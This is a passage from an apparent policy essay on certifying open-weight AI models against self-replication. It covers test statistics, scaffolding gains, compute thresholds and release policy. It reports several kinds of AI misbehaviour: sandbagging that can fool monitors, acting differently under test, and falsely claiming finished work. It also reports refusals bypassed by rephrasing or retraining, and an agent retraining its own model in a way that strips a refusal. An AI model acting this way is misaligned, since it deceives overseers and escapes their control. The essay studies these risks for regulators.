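If users will be able to turn on persistent memory, the test should allow it. Most published tests start each trial with no memory of earlier ones, so they measure a first attempt on an unfamiliar machine. A test without notes would have missed most of the improvement between generations in Zhou and Freeman's hardware experiment.

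Attempts that share notes are not independent, which complicates the counting. The assessor can count a series of, say, six such attempts as one trial and start the next series with an empty folder.

It is less clear whether sub-agents make a model stronger, since many of Palisade's runs failed at the handover to the second agent. Testing the model both with and without sub-agents is safer than assuming that one arrangement is stronger.

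The assessor then has to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which includes the wording of instructions, the time limit and the number of tokens per run. A single discouraging prompt or a short deadline can cause a failure that an ordinary user would fix in an afternoon. Palisade tried 22 versions of its instructions, varying the stated reason for the task and how much it told the copying agent. SOCK used indirect instructions, labelled "tame", by default, but also included direct ones. AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do. Since nobody can prove that no better prompt exists, the assessor should set a budget in advance and publish it.

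A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming without being told to. In a few cases, though, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. A search of written reasoning can't detect a model that holds back without writing about it, so a negative test result could still come from sandbagging.

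### What a run of failures proves

In Palisade's experiments, GPT-5 produced no working copy in 47 runs. It's natural to read that as a success rate of zero, and the usual formula for a margin of error seems to agree. For a success rate *p̂* in *n* trials, that formula gives

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*)

When *p̂* is zero, the margin is zero as well, however few trials there were. One failure would count as proof that success is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for small tests of language models, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval instead. With no successes, the Wilson interval starts at zero and its upper end simplifies to

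*z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

For 47 trials this gives 3.84 / 50.84, or about 7.6%. A system with a true success rate of 7.6% would fail all 47 trials about 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of 5%, this result would not be unusual, since it would occur about 9% of the time.

A rate of 5% may sound low enough to ignore, but publishing a model lets many people try. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at 5% is

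1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The table gives the same calculation for tests of different sizes. The last column assumes the worst rate that the interval allows.

| Trials, all failures | Highest true rate in the 95% interval | Chance of a success in 100 later attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.8% | over 99.9% |
| 47 | 7.6% | over 99.9% |
| 85 | 4.3% | 98.8% |
| 381 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,838 | 0.1% | 10% |

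The Fudan study and the Agent Matrix study each ran ten trials per model. Ten trials can show that a system is able to replicate, but they are far too few to show that it isn't. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 showed no overuse in the overload scenario, but that result is compatible with a true overuse rate of up to 28%.

Larger tests are feasible, since 381 two-hour trials would take about a month on one test network, or less than two days on 20. But the assessor needs that many trials for every combination of framework, memory and prompt the certificate will cover. A practical approach is to try each combination a few times, then run 381 fresh trials on each of those that get furthest.

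The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, a hundred users might all get stuck on the same missing package, which would make a success less likely than the table suggests. Users also have different frameworks and machines, and one unusually favourable combination may be enough for a success. The interval accounts only for chance within the test, so if the assessor chose a poor framework, even ten thousand runs would give a precise estimate only of how often the model succeeds with that framework.

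### Near misses and refusals

Recording milestones makes a negative result much more informative. With pass-or-fail scoring, a system that starts the model on the new machine and then misconfigures it gets the same score as one that never finds the machine. Claude Opus 4 rarely finished a copy in Palisade's tests, but an assessor would have seen from its milestones that it could already do much of the job.

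Milestones also show what is blocking success. If most runs end because of one missing package, a user who installs it by hand will get a very different result. The assessor can check this by starting some trials from a later milestone, with the obstacle already removed.

Test results should list refusals separately from failures. GPT-5.4 refused Palisade's task in 46 of 82 runs and produced 12 working copies in the other 36. Its success rate was 33% if refusals are excluded and 15% if they count as failures. The largest Qwen model accepted the task in 47 of 124 runs, and its corresponding rates were 19% and 7%.

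The relevant figure depends on who controls the model. The provider of a hosted model can maintain its refusals, so those refusals offer some protection. AISI notes that people can quickly and cheaply remove such safeguards from models with published weights. For the coding model, the relevant figure is therefore the rate among accepted runs. If a model refuses nearly everything, the assessor has learned very little about its ability and should test a version trained not to refuse.

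Some refusals look like failures. In the RepliBench tests, models sometimes claimed to have finished a task when they had done nothing, or left out a step that seemed ethically dubious without saying so. Automatic scoring would record both as a lack of ability, so somebody has to read at least a sample of the logs.

### An honest certificate

Suppose the assessor runs the coding model 100 times in each of four frameworks and gets no working copy. It would be tempting to pool the trials and report an upper limit of 1%. But pooling assumes that the success rate is the same in all four frameworks, and the point of using several was that it may not be. For any one framework the limit is 3.7%. An honest certificate might read as follows:

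> We told this model to copy itself to a second machine, for which it had the password. We removed the model's refusals before testing and gave it no internet access. We used four public frameworks, in the versions listed, and let it use notes and sub-agents. The model made no working copy in 100 accepted attempts per framework. For each framework, this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7%. In the best framework, 22 attempts got as far as starting the model on the second machine.

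The certificate should not say that the model "cannot replicate", or even that it is unlikely to do so once thousands of people have it. The figures apply only to these weights, in these frameworks, on this task, and don't show what the model could do in frameworks that don't exist yet. Since 22 of 100 attempts reached the second-to-last stage, a regulator would have good reason to expect that somebody will soon complete the task.

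A positive result is much easier to interpret than a negative one. One verified copy, made without hidden help from the testers, shows that the assembled system can replicate, even if later attempts fail. A regulator can therefore rely on such a test to impose duties on a system that replicates in it, but has much weaker grounds for exempting one that fails.

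## Allowing for frameworks that do not exist yet

The certificate for the coding model lists four agent frameworks by version. If the company publishes the weights in January, all four will probably have had several updates by June, and new frameworks will have appeared. The weights will be the same, but the certificate will describe systems that few people still use.

In the best framework, 22 of the 100 attempts started the model on the second machine but never produced a working copy. Suppose all 22 failed because the agent program couldn't find the new model's address, and an update makes the framework look it up automatically. If nothing else goes wrong, the success rate would rise from zero to about 22%. The framework's developers may make this update without ever thinking about replication, because every user needs an agent that can find its model.

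A new installation package, a guide the agent finds online, or notes from an earlier attempt could have the same effect. The assessor can't test any of these before they exist, so a certificate meant to last needs a safety margin. The right size for the margin depends on how much scaffolding can improve a fixed model.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Improvements on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a coding test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put such improvements on one scale by asking how much more computing power in training would produce the same improvement.

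Take a model trained with an amount of compute *C*, and measure its score on some task with the enhancement. Then estimate *C*′, the compute that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

*C*′ / *C*

For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. Its training took about 1.5 × 10²² operations. It beat GPT-3, whose training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. Toolformer could also use a translation system, but this did not improve its translations, so the gain on translation was 1.

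Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They worked from published results for 14 techniques of five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the gains were above 5 and many were above 20. These are some of their estimates:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
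|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that explores several lines of action | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
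| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Very few organisations can afford $50 million to train a model, but a great many can afford $5,000 to fine-tune one.

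But fine-tuning produces new weights, and the certificate covers only the old ones. The techniques that matter most here are those that leave the weights unchanged, such as prompting and agent frameworks. They use no training compute, but they require more compute at inference. A worm on television boxes could not realistically run 80 times as much inference, but the web firm probably could for the hour or two it takes to make a copy.

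### Why the measure breaks down for replication

For replication, *C*′ may not exist. A model without a framework can't copy itself however much compute went into its training, so there is no unenhanced model to compare with. Davidson and colleagues recognised this problem for agents in general. They gave no estimate of the gain for two of the scaffolding techniques they examined, and suggested comparing agent frameworks with each other instead.

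They made one such comparison, and it shows how fragile the numbers can be. On a question-answering benchmark, LATS scored 71 and a simpler framework, ReAct, scored 32, a difference of 39 points. GPT-4 had scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark, with roughly ten times the training compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is

10^(39/15) ≈ 400

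If a tenfold increase added 20 points, the gain would be only about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because it rests on two data points.

A gain can also be large because extra training does little for the task, so almost any improvement looks enormous by comparison. The same method gave one combination of techniques a gain of 1.2 million on a set of mathematics problems, which the paper treats as implausible. Researchers who propose a technique also tend to report the benchmarks on which it does well. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models than in the original experiments.

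The estimates are therefore good evidence that changes made after training can matter a lot even when they take little compute, but they don't measure the effect on replication. Measuring that would require testing models of different sizes from the same family on the same replication task, once in a basic loop and once in a better framework.

### Two weeks of work on a framework

More recent studies mostly compare frameworks directly, without converting the results into compute. AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's framework for cyber tasks, changing the command-line tool, the standing instructions and how the agent handled long tasks. The model's success rate was nearly ten percentage points higher than with AISI's previous best framework.

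The new framework also reached a success rate of 25% with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised framework needed. This matters for replication because many of the failed runs at Palisade ended when the agent ran out of room or time. A framework that does the same work in fewer tokens might let some of those runs produce a copy.

AISI describes the ten-point improvement in one place as a gain on the development tasks, but says elsewhere that the researchers tuned on a separate set, so it is unclear whether they tuned and tested on the same tasks. If they did, the improvement on new tasks would probably be smaller.

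### Commercial frameworks that added nothing

METR got a very different result when it compared its own simple frameworks with two commercial ones. It used the time horizon, a metric that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task in a large set, then find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes these people two hours.

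Many people assumed that METR was underestimating the models, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put so much work into their own coding frameworks, Claude Code and Codex. To test this, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with earlier runs in its own frameworks. The earlier Opus 4.5 runs used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action and sees the result. The earlier GPT-5 runs used Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them before the framework carries out the highest-rated one.

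Neither commercial framework was clearly better than the one METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex may have been slightly worse than Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR's earlier trials with other models had not shown major improvements either.

The researcher checked several possible explanations. The scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so the researcher rescored those runs. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. A version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better in Codex, but the researcher doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

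The transcripts suggest another reason. Programmers usually correct Claude Code and Codex as they work, but METR's agents ran without a user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though no one was there to reply. Opus 4.5 sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after the plan had turned out badly.

A moderate difference between the two frameworks could still have gone unnoticed, because time horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) estimates Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Running both frameworks on the same tasks removes only some of this uncertainty.

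AISI and METR tested different changes, which probably explains much of the disagreement. METR replaced one general framework with another, while AISI adapted a framework to the kind of task it would test the model on. Someone who wants a coding agent to copy itself would do what AISI did, as the Toronto group did when it wrote special tools for installing its worm. METR's result is therefore reassuring about ordinary updates to coding frameworks, but much less so about someone who spends two weeks adapting a framework for replication.

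### What a compute limit misses

Some proposed and existing rules apply only to models whose training took more than a certain number of operations. These limits are convenient because a developer can calculate the number in advance, and very large training runs are hard to hide. They rely on training compute being a reasonable stand-in for what a model can do.

Better scaffolding weakens that assumption. Suppose a model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and a new framework has a compute-equivalent gain of five on some task. With the framework, the model performs that task like one trained on 10²⁶ operations. A limit of 5 × 10²⁵ would cover a model trained on 10²⁶ operations but not this one, even though the two do the task equally well.

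If the limit is *L* and a framework's gain is *g*, any model trained on between *L*/*g* and *L* operations can perform like a model above the limit without being subject to the rule. Lowering the limit to *L*/*g* closes this gap only until somebody finds a framework with a gain greater than *g*.

Progress in training also erodes the limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Anthropic recently showed how far this has gone in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train,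 including some that set new performance records.

backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. A reply to that post notes that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models used more. Still, a rule that began at 10²⁶ would miss many of the year's strongest models, even with no improvement in frameworks.

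IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, came to the same conclusion, that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how much it speeds up AI research. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers. McCandlish expects this limit to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

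Even a limit of 10²⁵ training operations is too high to address replication. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, a model with 14 billion parameters would have to train on about 119 trillion tokens to reach it, more than three times the 36 trillion used for Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen2.5-14B, which replicated in three of its ten trials at Fudan, was therefore almost certainly below the limit. A limit low enough to include it would also include many models that nobody worries about.

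Pachocki's proposal would replace compute with pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Loss has a similar weakness. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The index combines results from different test set-ups, so small differences may not mean much. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 and still scored lower, at 137 against 149. Neither compute nor loss changes when a user installs a framework.

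Limits on the total compute that companies use to improve AI would have the same gap. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for such a limit that treats activities needing little compute as negligible. That is sensible if the aim is to slow the training of ever stronger models. But writing a framework takes very little compute, so the limit would not stop a system from gaining the ability to replicate that way.

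### A fixed multiplier

The simplest safety margin is to multiply every model's training compute by a fixed factor that represents the assumed gain from future frameworks. With a factor of five, the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would have the same duties as the developer of one trained with 10²⁶. Developers would know their duties before they started training, and the regulator wouldn't have to test anything.

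The multiplier is hard to choose. The estimates from 2023 would support 5 or 20, while METR's comparison would support a number close to 1. Several enhancements together could bring a larger gain than any one alone, but two fivefold gains probably don't combine to make 25, since Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns. They had too little data to say how strongly returns diminish.

The gain may also depend on model size. Step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones, so a multiplier measured on small models could be too low for large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses the same problem for improvements in training methods, using an invented example of an improvement worth a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and 4 at 10²⁵. In the Toronto worm, a small model needed special tools most,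 so for replication the gain could instead be larger for small models.

An assessor can build the margin into the test instead of expressing it in compute. Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", in which protective measures start before a model's capabilities reach a dangerous level. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

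For the coding model, duties could begin once 10% of attempts in any framework start the model on the second machine. The model reached that milestone in 22% of attempts, so duties would apply even though it never made a working copy. This seems to me a better margin than a multiplier on compute, because it at least concerns the right task. It still fails if a new framework does several stages for the model. A model that never gets past the first milestone would look very safe, but could make copies as soon as someone wrote a script to handle the remaining stages.

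### Periodic retesting

A regulator can also give each certificate an expiry date and have the assessor repeat the test with the frameworks available at that time. The regulator then doesn't have to guess how large future gains will be, and the repeated test accounts for every kind of change, including better packages and guides.

The main weakness of periodic retesting is delay. If tests are six months apart and a framework that makes replication possible can appear at any time, it will on average be three months old when the next test begins. A test of 381 two-hour trials takes another month on a single test network. People would therefore rely on an outdated certificate for about four months. The assessor can shorten this by retesting whenever a major framework comes out, but will never see the frameworks that people keep private.

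Retesting also takes a lot of time. Suppose 50 models are each certified for four frameworks. At 381 trials for each pairing of model and framework, one round would take about 152,000 hours, enough to keep 35 test networks running day and night for six months. Testers already struggle to keep up with new models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that some measurements come late and some models are not measured at all because capacity is limited.

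Forecasts can cover part of the time between tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, "rogue replication" was one of the two main dangers it considered. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It then projected the trend forward by six months on aggressive assumptions and concluded that further development would pose little risk if the trend held. However, it could not rule out a break in the trend, for instance from an algorithmic breakthrough.

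That forecast was about later models. There is no comparable trend for frameworks around a fixed model. Even the narrowing gap between frameworks on SWE-bench is hard to project forward. AISI suggests the gap may have narrowed only because the benchmark had become too easy or framework developers had not caught up with the newest models.

### A stronger model as a proxy

The assessor can estimate what better frameworks would add by testing a stronger model in the frameworks that exist now. If the stronger model can't replicate either, the weaker one is probably not close to doing so. This method works for agents, where compute-equivalent gain does not, and gives an answer before publication. A stronger model is usually available, since AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. The developer of the world's most capable model can't use this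 method because it has no stronger model to test.

The stronger model will often be a hosted one that can't copy its own weights. In that case, the assessor could have it copy the coding model's files instead, as Palisade did when it had Claude copy Qwen's. The test would then show whether a better model can do the copying.

Testing a stronger, newer model in a basic loop can still underestimate what an older model could do in a good framework. AISI found that on SWE-bench, even the newest models in a basic loop had not matched the previous generation's best agent. The risk of underestimating is greater for a narrow task like replication, where a few special tools can make up for a lot of general ability.

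The proxy can also overstate what a weaker model could do with a better framework. Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4 with the same single tool, but that doesn't show that any framework could make Opus 4 perform as well. Even the elaborate Toronto framework couldn't fix its model's faulty code. If the assessor assumes the weaker model will eventually succeed at everything a stronger one can do, hardly any coding model will get a certificate.

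Looking at where the two models fail is more useful. If the coding model stops at a missing package and the stronger model gets past it by reading an error message more carefully, a framework could supply the same hint. If the stronger model succeeds because it writes better code, a framework is less likely to close the gap. The assessor can check by giving the coding model the missing hint and rerunning the trials.

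The three margins work best together. Testing with a stronger model and setting a low threshold for milestones give the regulator some protection on the day of release, and retesting corrects the estimate later. But retesting helps only if somebody can act on a bad result. The company in the running case can't once it has published the weights, so its margin has to be large enough before then.

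## What changes when the weights are released

Before the company publishes its coding model, it can respond to a bad test result by delaying the release, training the model further, or keeping it on its own servers. After publication, it can offer a better version but can't take back the old one.

### Hosted and open-weight models compared

If the company had kept the model on its servers and sold access to it, the web firm could still have installed the same agent framework, and the employee could still have typed the same request. The main difference would have been what anyone else could do about it.

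| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can add scaffolding | Any customer | Anyone with the file and a suitable computer |
| Who sees what the agent does | The user, and the provider through the requests it receives | The user, and any company the user pays to run the model |
| Who can cut off access | The provider, for one customer or for everyone | Nobody, once the file is on a private machine |
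| Who can change the weights | The provider, or customers using a service it controls | Anyone with the file |
| What happens when someone finds a flaw | The provider can correct the model for every customer at once | The developer can publish a new version, which users may ignore |

Hosting a model therefore does little to stop people from building a replicating system around it, but it does give the provider a chance to notice. The framework sends the model the goal, the commands and their output, so the provider receives a fairly complete record of an agent setting itself up on another server. However, that record would look much like any other server job, and the provider couldn't tell from it whether the agent had permission to use the second machine.

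Using an open-weight model isn't always private. Many people pay a cloud company to run one because powerful graphics processors are expensive, and that company can monitor its customers and cut them off. But a customer who loses access can go to another company or buy a machine. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) makes the general point that developers can't apply monitoring and user bans universally once the weights are public.

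The last row of the table matters most for replication, because new frameworks can reveal a problem months after the original test. Suppose a retest in June finds that the coding model can now copy itself. If the model is hosted, the company can train it to ask for confirmation before starting another agent, and every customer gets the new version the same day. If the weights are public, the company can publish the corrected version, but anyone who wants a model that copies itself without asking will keep the January version.

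### Why nobody can recall the file

A recall of a physical product can succeed even if it misses a few items, but a single remaining copy can undo a recall of model weights. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the coding model and the company persuades 99% of them to delete it. Any one of the other 100 can put the file back online for everybody else. The company can withdraw the licence, which may matter to a business that fears a lawsuit, but the file works without one.

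Published weights also make replication easier, because an agent can download them instead of copying them from the machine it started on. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded weights on their own initiative. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6, which was installing Qwen's weights, not its own.

To copy itself to a new machine, an agent that runs on a public model needs to send only its framework, its text files and the model's name. That is almost as little as the OpenClaw-style agents described earlier send, but the copy doesn't depend on a model provider once the new machine has downloaded the model. Downloading the largest Qwen model takes more than two and a half hours at 100 megabits a second. But the file comes from a popular website and the original machine sends out very little, so a company that looked only for large files leaving its network would miss the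 copying.

The website could remove the model or block the machine that requests it, but that would stop only the agents that rely on the download. Others could copy the weights directly, as most of Palisade's agents did.

### What refusals can protect

A developer can't correct every copy of a model after publishing it, so it has to build any protection into the weights before release. The usual method is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused Palisade's task in 77 of 124 runs (62%) against the first target.

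A user could often get past a 62% refusal rate by trying again. If each run were independent, five attempts would all be refused in only about 9% of cases (0.62⁵ ≈ 0.09). Refusals also depend heavily on the set-up. The same model refused none of the 114 runs against the second target and 327 of the 421 against the third. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the instructions or other details of the set-up. Air and colleagues report that describing the task differently could get past the refusals. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused its cyber tasks but usually needed only a few more attempts.

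The Qwen models typically objected to the task as "unauthorized access", so they were refusing the break-in. At the web firm, the employee supplies a password and asks for ordinary server work, so there is no break-in to refuse. A model that refused such requests would be of little use for deploying software.

Further training can remove refusals altogether. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model can test the result before anyone uses it, but nobody has to approve changes to published weights. Refusals may still stop casual users, but they offer much less protection against a criminal willing to spend some time retraining the model.

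### Filtering and tamper resistance

A developer could instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Some of the best evidence for this approach concerns biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with text about biological threats removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Their resistance was more than ten times better than that of safeguards added after training, and they were no worse at unrelated tasks. But they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt.

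Filtering training data suits biological weapons knowledge because relatively few documents contain the dangerous details, and most users never need them. Replication relies on ordinary server skills. Instructions for these appear throughout the manuals and public code that make a coding model useful, so removing them would ruin the model as a coding tool.

A developer could try a narrower filter that removes only guides to running language models. This might help a little, since many replication attempts fail while starting the model on the new machine. But an agent can find those guides online or read the manual that comes with the software, and a framework can supply them, as the Toronto framework did with descriptions of new flaws. A narrow filter would probably delay weak models on closed networks more than capable ones with internet access.

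Developers of tamper-resistant models try to train them so that later training can't easily restore a removed ability or remove a refusal. *Deep Ignorance* reports that safeguards added after training had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps of deliberate retraining. Even a perfect method would have a limited effect here, because an agent framework doesn't change the weights. Tamper resistance could make a refusal to break into computers last longer, which would help against worms. It wouldn't affect the web firm, because the model has no reason to refuse that work and nobody needs to retrain it.

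### An agent that retrained its own model

Published weights can also change without anyone deciding to change them, as the security company Irregular demonstrated in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026). Irregular ran two instances of one open-weight model. One powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both loaded their weights from the same file.

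The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language the researchers had invented. Kelp was not in the model's training data, and the application scored 0% on a set of test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle such queries correctly. They did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, tests, training software and the weights, and it could deploy a new version.

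The agent traced the incorrect outputs to the shared model, so it fine-tuned that model and swapped in the new version. The application and every future instance of the agent then ran on the new weights.

Fine-tuning required no ability beyond what a coding agent already has. The framework can run a training program like any other tool, and the output is another file. Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had training software and access to the weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application. Capable models sometimes proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

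The experiment's conditions favoured retraining. The model knew nothing about kelp, so training was a sensible repair, and the agent already had everything it needed. The web firm's agent would have to install training software first, and fine-tuning usually takes more memory than running a model. The experiment is good evidence that routine maintenance can lead to retraining, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary companies.

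The side effects are more worrying than the repair. Irregular showed that an updated model could absorb sensitive information and later repeat it without access to the original source. In another demonstration, the agent's retraining removed a learned refusal. The change affected every service that used the shared model, so a firm could lose a protection while fixing an unrelated problem.

The sample clause assumes that a person trains a model for some purpose and other people use it afterwards, but Irregular's agent did the training during use. If the web firm's employee asked the agent to fix new copies of itself that kept failing to start, the agent might collect records of successful installations and fine-tune the model on them. The clause would apply if the firm had done this deliberately, but the employee only wanted a working server, and the agent chose the method. A court might hold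 the firm responsible for its agent's actions, but it would still have to find someone who had the forbidden objective.

A definition of training may not cover every change to the weights either. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a model edits its own weights. If the law defined training as adjusting a model on a body of data, an edit that used no such data could fall outside the definition.

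Retraining also undermines a test certificate, because the certificate covers only one set of weights. The web firm could detect a change by comparing a digital fingerprint of the file with the one on the certificate. It could also stop the agent from writing to the file. Irregular recommends that companies decide in advance whether an agent may change the model and who must approve the result. But a restriction on one machine does not automatically carry over to another, and if the agent sets up a copy on a machine it fully controls, it can set the permissions there.

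An agent running on a hosted model can't do any of this to its own model, because it can't access the weights. If the provider sells fine-tuning, the agent could order it, but the provider would then have a record of the order and the new model.

### How far open models trail the best hosted ones

Hosted models usually gain an ability before open-weight models do, which gives a regulator some warning. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

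Results for cyber tasks matter more here, because a worm has to break into machines. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best hosted models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer tests. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes later estimates.

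| Type of task | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

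It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, so its newer result suggests open models were catching up. Epoch AI's October estimate is higher, but it is based on different tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Two hosted models made unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim to know whether open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

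None of these figures measures replication, and Palisade's results suggest that the lag for replication can be shorter. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and succeeded in 33% of the runs it accepted. By early May, Palisade had found the same rate for Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model. The comparison is rough, because the two models used different frameworks and GPT-5.4 had to install a larger model than Qwen did. Both were also far behind Claude Opus 4.6. Still, a regulator who expected open models to take at least four months to match GPT-5.4's success rate would have been wrong.

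The warning is useful only if somebody tests new hosted models for replication soon after they appear. Even then, a regulator would have only four to seven months. That could be enough time to retest open models that are close to the same level, warn cloud companies, and advise owners of vulnerable machines, but it would rarely be enough to pass a law. A better framework could also shorten the warning period, since AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

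A regulator could allow more time for testing by asking developers to host a model before they release its weights. If the company hosted the coding model for six months, the assessor could test it in newly released frameworks, and the company could see what its customers' agents did with it. Either could lead the company to decide against releasing the weights. But a delay would bind only the developers a regulator has power over. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two models AISI tested as candidates for the leading open-weight model, both come from Chinese companies. A British or American delay would not apply to a model released in China, even though people everywhere could download it.

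Abilities then move to cheaper hardware. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B is within Epoch AI's size limit for such cards, and renting a machine that can run it costs $1 to $2 an hour. The experiment with television boxes showed that household devices are much more limited, but a regulator can't count on a shortage of data center chips for long.

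### The case for open release

Much of the evidence about replication exists because developers published their weights. The Fudan, Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic researchers all relied on open models. Without open weights, outsiders would have to trust the developers' own tests, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's early tests were more reassuring than the Fudan results. Some safety research, including part of AISI's work, requires direct access to the weights.

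Open models also give users independence. A hospital or a government can run one without sending its data to the developer. The model will keep working even if the developer raises its prices, changes the product or goes out of business. A provider that can shut down a replicating agent can also shut down any other customer. If capable models were available only through providers, a few companies would decide who could use them and for what. Someone who distrusts those companies, or the governments that can pressure them, has a good reason to want models that nobody can switch off.

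Competition is another benefit. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Open models can also be far cheaper. One of AISI's long cyber tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable on that test. Low prices help people who couldn't otherwise afford an agent, including those who would use it to secure their own systems.

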